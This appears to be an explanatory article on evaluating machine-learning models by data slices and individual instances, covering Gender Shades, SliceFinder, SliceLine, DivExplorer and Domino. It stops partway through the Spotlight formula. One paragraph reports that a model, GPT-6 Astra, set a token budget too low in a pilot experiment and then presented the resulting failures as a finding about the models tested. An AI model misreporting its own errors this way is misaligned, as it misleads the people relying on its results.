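# Evaluating Models by Slices and Instances: What They Have Learned and What Their Errors Cost

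## What does a single accuracy figure leave out?

Slice-based and instance-based evaluation are methods for studying the errors of machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples. Developers usually summarize a model's performance in one overall number. Slice-based evaluation breaks that number down by meaningful parts of the test data, such as night-time photographs or questions in Spanish. Instance-based evaluation examines what the model did in individual cases. Researchers, auditors and companies use the two together, mostly to find out whether a model with a good overall score has weaknesses that would matter in a particular use.

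### Test sets, instances and slices

An evaluation normally starts from a test set, a collection of cases with known correct answers that the developers kept out of the model's training. The model produces an output for each case, and the evaluator scores it. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) also mentions scoring by speed, output quality or the total reward that a system collects. An instance is one test case together with the model's output for it. Researchers who work on benchmarks, the standard test sets on which many groups compare their models, usually call it an item. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test instances that the model gets right.

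A slice is a subset of the test data whose instances share a property that a person can state, such as scans from the older of the hospital's two machines. The shared property can also be the correct answer itself, as with patients who have the disease. A slice's support is the number of instances in it.

A model that answers a yes-or-no question can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a "yes" where the truth is "no", such as an alarm over a healthy patient's scan. A false negative is a "no" where the truth is "yes", such as a missed tumour. Aggregate accuracy counts each as one error. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right on 950 scans, or 95%, but misses every patient who is ill. A program that finds all 50 cancers and raises 50 false alarms has the same accuracy, though no hospital would treat the two programs as interchangeable.

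### An average that depends on slice sizes

Aggregate accuracy is the average of the slice accuracies, with each slice counting in proportion to its size. To see why, divide a test set of n instances into slices so that every instance falls into exactly one of them. Let slice k hold n_k instances, of which the model gets c_k right, so that its accuracy is a_k = c_k / n_k. Aggregate accuracy A is the total number right divided by n:

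A = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_K) / n = (n_1/n) · a_1 + (n_2/n) · a_2 + … + (n_K/n) · a_K

The second step just replaces c_k with n_k · a_k. The formula fails when slices overlap, because it counts some instances twice, but it always holds for any one slice and the rest of the test set.

An invented example shows how much the average can conceal. A model reads the postcodes on 1,000 parcels, 50 of which have handwritten labels.

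| Part of the test set | Instances | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten labels | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| All other labels | 950 | 920 | 30 | 96.8% |
| Whole test set | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The handwritten labels contribute 0.05 × 60%, or 3 points, and the others contribute 92 points, for an overall accuracy of 95%. The slice holds 5% of the data and 40% of the errors. Its performance gap is the accuracy on some reference set minus the accuracy on the slice. The gap is 35 points if the reference is the whole test set and 36.8 points if it is the data outside the slice. For a weak slice, the whole-set figure is always smaller because the whole set includes the slice, and the difference is considerable when the slice is large. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the reference.

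By the same arithmetic, the error rate of a slice that makes up a share w of the data cannot exceed (1 − A)/w, where A is the aggregate accuracy. If A is 95%, the limit is 25% for a slice with a fifth of the data. For a slice with 5% of the data the limit is 100%, so the model could fail on every handwritten label, succeed on everything else and still score 95%. High aggregate accuracy therefore limits the error rate on large slices but gives no guarantee for small ones. It also gives developers little reason to fix small slices, because getting every handwritten label right would raise aggregate accuracy by only two points, the same gain as fixing 20 scattered errors elsewhere.

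Whoever assembled the test set also determined the weights in the formula. In a town where half the parcels have handwritten labels, the same model's overall accuracy will be about 78%, even though its accuracy on each kind of label is unchanged.

### A merged index and work graded by hand

Researchers test general-purpose models on many benchmarks, and summarising the results means averaging again, this time across benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. A simple average gives a task about understanding sports as much weight as one about causal reasoning, a choice that usually goes unexplained.

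Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses a more elaborate method to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the relative difficulty of the benchmarks from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones. There is decent empirical support for such a number, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories.

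A model that leads overall can still trail in a particular area, and that may be the area a buyer cares about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company choosing a programming model by overall ranking alone would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

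Epoch's staff have also compared models on their own office's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the study of AI data centres. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context that a new employee would get, and had one attempt per task without human help. The score was the share of rubric items that the output met, and the rubric listed the requirements that Epoch would apply to a human employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Their index scores at that date, which Epoch had revised upwards, were also similar, at 166 and 169.

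Models with similar index scores can differ when people grade their work. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but when people graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

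These results show that models tied on a broad index can be either tied or far apart on the work a given organisation wants done. The 17-point gap is not evidence of a weak slice within a single test set, because the index and the hand grades come from different tests. Luck may also account for part of the gap. The October round had 11 tasks with one attempt at each, and in a test that size a single disastrous run can lower a simple average by as much as nine points.

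The hand grade is also an average that hides detail. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% may come mostly from the easier rubric items, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. Reading individual cases can also reveal a specific danger in handing over experimental work that can't be seen from the 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

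### From *Gender Shades* to published instance results

The best-known early case where breaking results down by group overturned a good overall score is *Gender Shades*. In it, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. They first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of face images and 86.2% of another. They then assembled a new collection balanced by gender and skin type, which they classified on a dermatologists' scale, and compared results for four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

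Darker-skinned women had the highest error rates, up to 34.7%, while none of the three systems had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Burnell and colleagues point to one system with 90% overall accuracy that misclassified 34.5% of the darker-skinned women and 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. They add that the same system, unchanged, would have scored far higher on a test set of only light-skinned faces.

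A high error rate in a small group can go unnoticed because it has little effect on the weighted average. In the collection where 86.2% of people are lighter-skinned, darker-skinned women would make up about 7% of the data if half of the darker-skinned people were women. An error rate of 34.7% among them would then lower aggregate accuracy by 2.4 points. The choice of slices also mattered. Buolamwini and Gebru divided the data by both gender and skin type. A breakdown by gender alone would have averaged darker-skinned women with lighter-skinned women, for whom the systems worked better.

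Buolamwini and Gebru had to build a test set and run the systems themselves. Burnell and colleagues, a group of 16 researchers from universities and companies, argued five years later that outsiders should not have to. They made four recommendations:

1. Reports should break performance down by features of the problem that researchers expect, or have shown, to affect it, and should explain any decision to aggregate.
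2. Benchmarks should test specific capabilities, vary systematically on the important features and carry annotations of those features for each instance.
3. Developers should release every recorded result for every system on every instance.
4. They should also release the information about each test instance, including its label and annotated features.

Releasing the instance results is perhaps the most useful of these, because it lets other people define slices the developers never thought of. It was also rare. The paper cites a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. Burnell and colleagues blame short conference papers, a research culture centred on leaderboards, the work of cleaning and documenting data, and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. There were exceptions, such as the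 language-model benchmark HELM, whose developers published results for each instance.

The paper acknowledges that annotation takes work and that privacy sometimes rules out releasing results. It also acknowledges that dividing a test set into small slices produces chance differences, so it calls for large, varied test sets and for evaluators to name the important features in advance where they can. No breakdown can reveal a weakness on cases missing from the test set, and the usual method of splitting one big dataset at random does not ensure that the test set covers the problem.

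### Three things an evaluator may want to know

Where a model fails, what it has learned and how much harm its errors do are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

Scoring a system separately on different slices of a benchmark shows where it is weak. On a spatial-reasoning benchmark that Burnell and colleagues discuss, systems did much worse on problems about the concept "boundary" than on problems about "top" or "bottom". This suggests that boundaries are harder to learn, but a low score alone does not show what the systems were doing instead of reasoning correctly.

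A model can also learn the wrong thing without failing anywhere in the test set. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that was excellent at telling ships, horses and other categories apart, but closer study showed that it relied on the background and on watermarks naming the picture's source. If the test pictures carry the same watermarks as the training pictures, accuracy can be high on every slice anyone thinks to check, and the weakness appears only when the watermarks are gone. To discover it, someone has to examine individual instances and ask which part of the image produced the answer.

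The harm an error does depends on how the model is used. In a study of breast cancer screening that the same paper describes, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers could not readily explain why. If a radiologist also reads every scan, such a miss may only lead to a disagreement and a second look, but if the system reads alone, the patient goes home with an untreated cancer.

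## How are weak slices found when the data has labelled attributes?

Records about loan applicants or patients usually come as a table, with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as age or occupation. An evaluator who adds a column showing whether the model was right about each person can quickly compute the accuracy of any slice. Choosing which slices to compute is difficult, because even a modest table contains more slices than anyone could review.

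### Slices chosen by hand

In the oldest approach, a person chooses which slices to test. Buolamwini and Gebru, for instance, picked gender and skin type before they tested any system. Software can make such slices quicker to check. *Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that shows the results of several classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, as linked bar charts. A user clicks on a bar to select the cases it represents, and can then intersect two selections, merge them or subtract one from the other. Someone choosing between two models can select the cases that both got wrong and see which age groups they come from.

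Picking slices by hand works well when somebody already suspects a group, but it rarely finds a weakness nobody thought of. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) argue in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that practitioners often don't know a subject well enough to list its weak slices in advance, even after long exploration.

As a test case, Chung and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Most people checking it for bias would look at sex, and the model does do worse on men, with a gap of 0.28 on their scale. The gap for married people is about twice as large, at 0.58. It is 0.87 for the 94 people with a recorded capital gain of exactly 3,103, a slice few auditors would think to check, though the experiment did not test whether so small a slice could be weak by chance.

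### Every combination of attribute values

The alternative is to have a computer try the combinations. Nearly all automated methods for tables define a slice as a conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and" with at most one condition per attribute, such as "sex = male and age = 30 to 50". These descriptions are easy to read, but they can't describe every group. For example, "under 25 or over 65" is not a conjunction, though a Boxer user could build that group by merging two selections.

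Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), in *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, give a small example that can be checked by hand. A model decides on 16 loan applications and makes three errors. It turns down two European men who in fact repaid, one aged 30 to 50 and the other over 50, and it approves a Hispanic man aged 30 to 50 who did not repay. Slicing by sex, age and ethnicity, and keeping only slices with at least four applicants, gives this list:

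| Slice | Applicants | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 30 to 50 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| European men | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Men | 9 | 3 | 67% |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| European | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Over 50 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| All applicants | 16 | 3 | 81% |
| Hispanic | 6 | 1 | 83% |
| Women | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Under 30 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Black | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 81%, but it is 67% for the nine men and 100% for the seven women. With so few applicants, this difference could easily be due to chance. The two worst slices have the same accuracy but different kinds of error. Both errors among the European men are refusals of people who would have repaid, while the errors among the men aged 30 to 50 are one wrong refusal and one wrong approval.

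Even this table has far more slices than the list shows. Each attribute can either take one of its values or stay open, so an attribute with d values offers d + 1 choices. For m attributes the number of slices, leaving out the whole table, is

(d_1 + 1) × (d_2 + 1) × … × (d_m + 1) − 1

For the loans, that comes to 3 × 4 × 4 − 1 = 47 slices, and only ten of them contain four or more applicants. Ten attributes with five values each give about 60 million slices, and twenty such attributes give more than three quadrillion. Allowing at most three conditions per slice reduces the count for ten attributes from about 60 million to 16,175.

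The other main way to shorten the search is to use minimum support, the smallest number of instances a slice must have. Adding a condition never makes a slice larger. If the minimum is four and a program has counted only two Black women among the applicants, it can skip every slice within that group, such as Black women under 30, without rereading the data. Programmers call this pruning. The idea comes from frequent itemset mining, the search for combinations of items that often occur together, for example in shopping baskets.

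Accuracy offers no such shortcut, because it can rise or fall as a group is narrowed. The model is 67% accurate on men, 50% accurate on men aged 30 to 50, and 100% accurate on the two men under 30. A program therefore cannot rule out a very weak slice just because accuracy on the larger group looks fine. Much of the difference between the methods below comes from how they handle this problem.

### SliceFinder: from general slices to specific ones

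Chung and colleagues' program, SliceFinder, looks for weak slices that are large and easy to describe. It compares each slice S with its counterpart S′, the data outside the slice, and begins with the model's loss, a number for each case that grows as the prediction gets worse. The size of the difference is

φ = √2 × (ψ(S) − ψ(S′)) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

where ψ is the average loss and σ² the variance of the losses within each group. This effect size expresses the gap in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the loan table, a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision gives the men an average of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9, and gives the women 0 for both. The effect size is √2 × (1/3) / √(2/9), which is exactly 1.

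SliceFinder also applies Welch's t-test, which asks whether a gap is larger than chance would readily produce:

t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S/|S| + σ²_S′/|S′|)

Here μ is again the average loss and |S| is the number of instances in the slice. Because the formula divides each variance by the size of its group, the same gap in average loss is stronger evidence when the groups are larger. Testing hundreds of slices will still raise some false alarms, so SliceFinder limits them with α-investing, a statistical procedure in which each test uses up part of a limited allowance for false alarms and each confirmed slice adds to it.

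The search then runs as follows:

1. Form every slice with a single condition and compute its effect size.
2. Put the slices that reach a threshold T in a queue, largest first, and set the others aside.
3. Test the queued slices for significance. Report those that pass and set aside those that fail.
4. If the user wants more slices, extend each slice that was set aside by one condition, skip any result that lies inside a slice already reported, and start again from the effect sizes.

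On the loan table with T at 0.4, and with the significance test left out, three single conditions qualify: men (1.00), people aged 30 to 50 (0.59) and Europeans (0.59). Men aged 30 to 50 are not reported, because they lie inside the slice "men". If the user raises T to 1.02, no single condition qualifies, and the search goes on to find men aged 30 to 50 and European men, both at 1.03. The choice of T therefore affects which weaknesses the search reports.

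Not searching within slices already reported keeps descriptions short and groups large, but it can hide where the errors actually occur. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, showed this with 50,000 artificial cases that had ten yes-or-no attributes. They placed errors only where three of the attributes, a, b and c, were all equal. With its default settings, SliceFinder returned six slices with two conditions each, such as a = 0 and b = 0, and searched no further. It found the two true slices only after they raised T to 1.65, which they could do because they already knew where the errors were.

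Chung and colleagues also tried two other ways of dividing the data. A decision tree, which splits the data repeatedly, one attribute at a time, produces readable slices, but they cannot overlap. Clustering, which groups similar cases, was much worse at recovering weak slices that the researchers had planted, and its groups don't come with descriptions. The step-by-step search recovered the planted slices best in a synthetic dataset.

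### SliceLine: one score for error and size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that SliceFinder's skipping rule might hide the slices with the largest errors, and that none of the existing programs could guarantee to find the worst ones. They replaced the thresholds with a single score:

sc = α × (ē_S/ē − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/|S| − 1)

In this formula, ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē is the average error in the whole dataset, and n is the number of rows. The first bracket grows as ē_S rises relative to ē. The second bracket is a penalty that grows as the slice gets smaller. The user sets α, the weight on error, between 0 and 1. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns the K slices with the highest scores above 0.

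For the loans, ē is 3/16. The men have an average error of 3/9, which is 1.78 times the overall figure, so the first bracket is 0.78. They number 9 of 16, so the second bracket is 16/9 − 1, again 0.78. For men aged 30 to 50 the average error is 2/4, or 2.67 times the overall figure, and the brackets are 1.67 and 3. With α at 0.95, the value in most of the paper's experiments, the scores are

- men: 0.95 × 0.78 − 0.05 × 0.78 = 0.70
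- men aged 30 to 50: 0.95 × 1.67 − 0.05 × 3 = 1.43

The smaller, weaker slice scores higher. When α is 0.6, men score 0.16 and men aged 30 to 50 score −0.20, so the order reverses and SliceLine would not return the smaller slice. The two slices tie when α is 5/7, or about 0.71.

The choice of α determines what share of all errors a slice must hold to score above 0. With α at 0.95, a slice with 5% of the data needs more than 10% of the errors. With α at 0.6, it needs more than 68%. At 0.5, no slice of any size can score above 0, because it would need more than 100% of the errors. The parcels with handwritten labels in the earlier postcode example have 5% of the data and 40% of the errors, so they would score 5.7 with α at 0.95 but −3.4 with α at 0.6.

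The choice of α matters in practice because published defaults differ. Sagadeeva and Boehm list 0.5 in their algorithm but mostly ran it at 0.95. SliceLine's *Slicefinder* in an open-source Python library (not the program by Chung and colleagues) defaults to an α of 0.6, a minimum support of 10 and at most four conditions. With those values, a user may get an empty list even when the model has a serious weakness in a small group.

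SliceLine avoids checking every slice by working out the best score each slice could have. A slice's size and total error cannot exceed those of any more general slice containing it. For example, SliceLine can rule out men over 50 when α is 0.95, the minimum support is 4 and the user wants only the top slice. There are nine men with three errors and five people over 50 with one error, so men over 50 can number at most five and account for at most one error. Their best possible score is 0.17, which they would get with one error among four men, the minimum allowed. The slice "men" has already scored 0.70, so SliceLine drops men over 50, and every slice within that group, without counting them. Men aged 30 to 50 could reach 1.43, so it does count those. It discards every slice of women immediately because the women have no errors.

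This pruning never discards a slice that belongs in the final list, so the list contains the highest-scoring slices for the chosen settings. Pruning also helps keep the search within memory. Sagadeeva and Boehm took a table of salaries with 397 rows and five attributes and doubled the rows and attributes. When they turned off pruning and the removal of duplicates, the search ran out of memory after four levels.

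The program also gains speed by finding each slice's rows through matrix multiplication, which computers do quickly and can easily divide among many processors. It codes each row as a string of zeros and ones, with one position for each attribute value, and codes each candidate slice in the same way. Multiplying the two sets of codes gives the number of a slice's conditions that each row meets. If that number equals the slice's total number of conditions, the row belongs to the slice.

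### DivExplorer: every slice above a minimum size

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis took a third route with a program called DivExplorer. It computes the result for every slice that meets the minimum support and leaves the ranking until afterwards. Its measure, divergence, is the rate of some outcome in the slice minus the rate in the whole dataset:

Δ_f(S) = f(S) − f(D)

The outcome f can be the error rate, the false-positive rate or the false-negative rate. For the last two, the program ignores rows irrelevant to that rate. The program compares each slice with all the data, whereas SliceFinder compares it with the data outside the slice. For the men in the loan table, the divergence in error rate is 14.6 points.

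The main test case was COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In data on 6,172 defendants, the overall false-positive rate was 8.8%, the share of those who did not reoffend but had received a high-risk score. When Pastor and colleagues first required each slice to hold at least 10% of the data, the highest false-positive rate was 30.8%, for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences.

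*Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) used a lower minimum slice size of 1.75%, or about 100 defendants, and found a different worst slice. It consisted of men under 25 with more than three prior offences, of any race, and had a false-positive rate of 68%. Both lists are valid, but they would give readers different ideas of who fares worst under the score. The 68% is also based on fewer people than the slice contains, because only those who did not reoffend can be false positives.

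To show which conditions matter most, DivExplorer uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The program adds a slice's conditions one at a time, measures how much each raises the divergence, and averages the results over all possible orders. For men aged 30 to 50 in the loan table, the error rate is 31.25 points above the overall rate. If "male" is added first, it contributes 14.6 points and the age range contributes another 16.7. If the age range is added first, it contributes 14.6 points and "male" contributes 16.7, so each condition's average share is 15.6 points. In the COMPAS slice of men aged 25 to 45, prior offences had the largest share, followed by race, and sex contributed little.

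A complete search can also find conditions that bring a slice's results closer to the average. African-American men had a false-positive rate 6.2 points above the overall rate, but for those with no prior offences the difference was only 0.9 points. A program that stops at the first weak slice would not find this smaller difference.

### Where to cut a number

All three programs need attributes with a limited number of values, so the evaluator must first divide ages, incomes and other numbers into ranges. Poorly chosen ranges can hide a weak slice. *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) gives an example from COMPAS, where the false-positive rate was 21.9% for defendants with more than three prior offences and 38.4% for those with more than eight. An evaluator who put everyone with more than three in a single group would have missed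 the higher rate.

Dividing attributes into finer ranges can also make a search miss weak slices, because each range contains less data. Defendants under 27 with more than eight prior offences make up only 1% of the data, which is too few if the minimum is 5%. Defendants under 27 with more than three prior offences make up 5% and have a false-positive rate of 37.7%, but a search that uses only the finer ranges never considers them as a group. Pastor and colleagues propose keeping ranges of several widths at once, arranged as a tree in which "more than three" divides into "four to eight" and "more than eight". The search can then combine a wide range on one attribute with a narrow range on another.

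The loan table has an example of this too, in the applicants' incomes, which Godfrey and colleagues did not use for slicing. Six of the men have an income of 50 or more in the table's units, and the model's three errors are all among them. That slice has the same 50% error rate as the two at the top of the list, but it is 1.5 times as large. With α at 0.95, SliceLine would score it 1.50 and rank it first. Choosing the cut at 50 after seeing the errors makes the result look better than it deserves, but the example still shows how much an automated search depends on the columns and ranges it is given.

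### Comparing two models on one table

SliceFinder needs almost no change to find slices where a new model does worse than the one it would replace. For each case, it subtracts the old model's loss from the new model's loss, then searches for slices where the difference is high.

Suppose a second model corrects the first model's three errors on men's loans but wrongly approves three women under 30. Both models then have an overall accuracy of 81%, but accuracy for men rises from 67% to 100% and accuracy for women falls from 100% to 57%. A search for slices where the two models' accuracy differs would immediately find the drop for women.

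Godfrey and colleagues describe two other measures for comparing models. Consensus is the share of cases on which the models make the same decision, which would be 10 of the 16 loans here. The other measure is whether the models rely on the same attributes, since two models can make the same decision based on different attributes. CAMO, a program for comparing models, supports both measures as well as differences in accuracy. Of the twelve programs that Godfrey and colleagues surveyed, only four compare models.

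### The worst slices or the most informative ones

The worst slices in a list are often variations of one another. When DivExplorer searched census data for high false-positive rates, the three worst slices all described married people in professional jobs, with extra conditions such as having no capital gains. To reduce this repetition, Pastor and colleagues remove any slice in which at least one condition hardly changes the divergence. With the cut-off at five points, this reduced the list from 4,534 slices to 40 and moved "married and professional", with no extra conditions, to the top.

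InfoMoD, another program in the survey by Godfrey and colleagues, and CAMO instead choose the slices that together best summarise how accuracy varies, including slices where the model does better than average. In the loan table, the two worst slices both include the same two European men aged 30 to 50. They leave out the men on whom the model made no errors, and they don't show that it made no errors on women. From the single line "women: 100%" and the overall accuracy of 81%, a reader can work out that accuracy on men is 67%.

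Which list is better depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for something to repair needs the worst slices, preferably without repeats. Someone deciding which applications the model can handle alone also needs to know where it is reliable, which a list of failures doesn't show.

The same kind of search works for other quantities, such as how much a rejected applicant would have to change to get a loan. It can also run on the training data. The programs GOPHER and FUME estimate how a model would behave if it had been trained without a given slice. Godfrey and colleagues imagine a dataset that lists federal employees, most of them men, with their household income instead of their own. A model trained on it would overestimate men's pay, and removing male federal employees from the training data would reduce the bias. A slice found this way points to a cause of the bias, which a weak slice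 in the test data cannot do alone.

### Run times and newer programs

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle for tables of ordinary size. These are published times for complete searches, except that SliceFinder stops once it has found the number of slices the user asked for:

| Program | Data | Rows | Attributes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SliceFinder, one processor | Census | about 30,000 | 15 | over 100 seconds |
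| SliceLine, up to 3 conditions | Census | 32,561 | 14 | 5.6 seconds |
| SliceLine, up to 6 conditions | Advertising clicks | 192 million | 39 | 42 minutes |
| DivExplorer, 1% minimum support | Census | 45,222 | 11 | under 20 seconds |
| DivExplorer, 1% minimum support | German credit | 1,000 | 21 | under 150 seconds |

The running times are not directly comparable, because SliceLine's census search ran on a server with 56 processor cores and its advertising search on a cluster of 13 machines, while DivExplorer ran on an ordinary PC. But they show that the number of attributes can matter more than the number of rows. The German credit table was DivExplorer's slowest although it has only 1,000 rows, because 21 attributes allow a huge number of combinations and a 1% minimum support allows any slice with at least ten people. In the advertising data, minimum support eliminated all but 209 of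 about 75.6 million single conditions. Closely correlated attributes remain a problem, because slices stay large however many conditions the program adds. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on such datasets.

Searching a sample also saves time. When Chung and colleagues ran SliceFinder on 1/128 of the census data, fewer than 250 people, the slices it found matched those from the full data with an accuracy of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines a minimum slice size with a significance threshold. One version decides which slice to extend next using a queue of candidates ordered by p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the slice were really no weaker.

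More recent work gives users some control over the search again. *Divisi* (2025) runs inside the notebooks where data scientists write and test code. It uses a fast approximate search instead of one guaranteed to be complete, so that users can change the ranking, refine a slice and see on a map how the slices overlap. Thirteen practitioners tried it while thinking aloud, and the researchers concluded that it encouraged more thorough exploration. Godfrey and colleagues want to go further, with one interactive tool that would let users slice a dataset in different ways and steer the search towards the slices they care about.

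## How are weak slices found in images that carry no labels for them?

The programs that find weak slices in tables search through columns, but a chest X-ray is a grid of grey values that comes with only a diagnosis and perhaps the patient's age. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models for detecting collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, some of whom may not have been treated yet. The table programs could find this slice only if somebody had first recorded, for every X-ray, whether a drain is visible.

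Slice discovery is the automated search for slices on which a model does badly, and the methods for images try to do it without such records. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines what they are looking for. An error attribute is a property for which, among images with the same true label y,

e(images of y with the property) ≫ e(images of y without it)

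where e is the error rate. The reference set for patients without a drain is therefore other patients with collapsed lungs, not all X-rays. Otherwise a model that misses many sick people would seem to have a problem with every property that is common among the sick.

### Embed, group, describe

Most methods work in three steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together.
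2. A clustering program searches for groups of images that lie close together and on which the model makes many errors.
3. A person or another program states in words what the images in each group have in common.

The embedding can come from the model under test or from an outside network. In the model under test, the last hidden layer reduces each image to a list of numbers, 512 of them in ResNet-18, a small standard classifier that many of these studies used. The choice of embedding limits which slices clustering can find, because no clustering program can pick out the patients without drains if the embedding mixes them with the others.

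The second step has to balance similarity and error when it groups images. Grouping by similarity alone may just collect X-rays from the same machine, whether or not the model gets them wrong, while using only error produces a set of mistakes with nothing in common. A useful group needs coherence, meaning that its members share one property that a person can describe.

Even a coherent group of errors can make a model seem less accurate on a slice than it is. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method groups only the other 10%, the model's accuracy on that group is 0%, and a reader may conclude that it always fails on zebras with people. Measuring accuracy on the slice requires all the pictures of zebras with people, including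 those the model got right.

### Domino

Most later papers compare their methods with Domino, and much current benchmark practice comes from its test procedure. Domino embeds ordinary photographs with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a picture of a lake lies near the words "a photo of a lake". CLIP represents X-rays and brain recordings poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on medical data paired with doctors' reports.

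Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that the images come from a fixed number of groups. Each group j has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. For image i, let z_i be the embedding, y_i the true label and ŷ_i the model's prediction. Domino adjusts the groups until this total is as large as it can make it:

ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

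P(j) is the share of images in group j, and the other terms measure how well the image's embedding, label and prediction fit that group. The algorithm alternates between estimating which group each image belongs to and updating the groups to match those estimates.

The exponent γ sets the weight on errors. Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung that the model missed, and two groups have the same mix of true labels. The model predicts "healthy" for 90% of images in group A and 45% in group B. With γ at 1, the model's prediction favours placing the X-ray in group A by a factor of 2. With γ at 10, the value in the paper, it favours group A by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. An embedding of a hundred or more numbers can easily outweigh a factor of 2. The researchers also tried simply adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number, but this often failed to find weak slices, probably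 because the other numbers outweighed the loss. They advise lowering γ if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them.

Domino models 25 groups, many of which contain mostly correct predictions, so it returns only those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. If 90% of a group's patients are ill and the model predicts illness for 20%, the shares differ by 0.7 for "ill" and 0.7 for "healthy", giving a score of 1.4 out of a possible 2. A group with equal numbers of missed patients and false alarms would score 0 despite its errors, because the two mixes would be identical. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each group almost entirely from one kind of outcome, such as missed patients.

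In the last step, Domino captions each group. It averages the group's image embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. An invented example with two numbers per embedding shows why it subtracts. A group of bird images has an average of (0.8, 0.6), all birds have an average of (0.8, 0.1), and the phrases "bird" and "lake" are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the subtraction, "bird" scores 0.8 and "lake" scores 0.6, so Domino picks "bird", but an evaluator already knows the images show birds. With the subtraction, the group is at (0, 0.5), so "bird" scores 0 and Domino picks "lake", which scores 0.5.

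Domino takes its phrases from a prepared list. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of …". The list limits how Domino can describe a slice, and it can also produce nonsense. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes "a photo of setup by banana" from an earlier study, and cites another in which users were confused when they tried to act on such results.

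### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Domino's grouping step grew out of Spotlight, a simpler method that d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) had published the year before. Spotlight uses the last hidden layer of the model under test and searches it for one region where the loss is high. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ, which is larger when the region is narrower. An image with embedding x_i gets the weight

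k_i = max(1 − τ · ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

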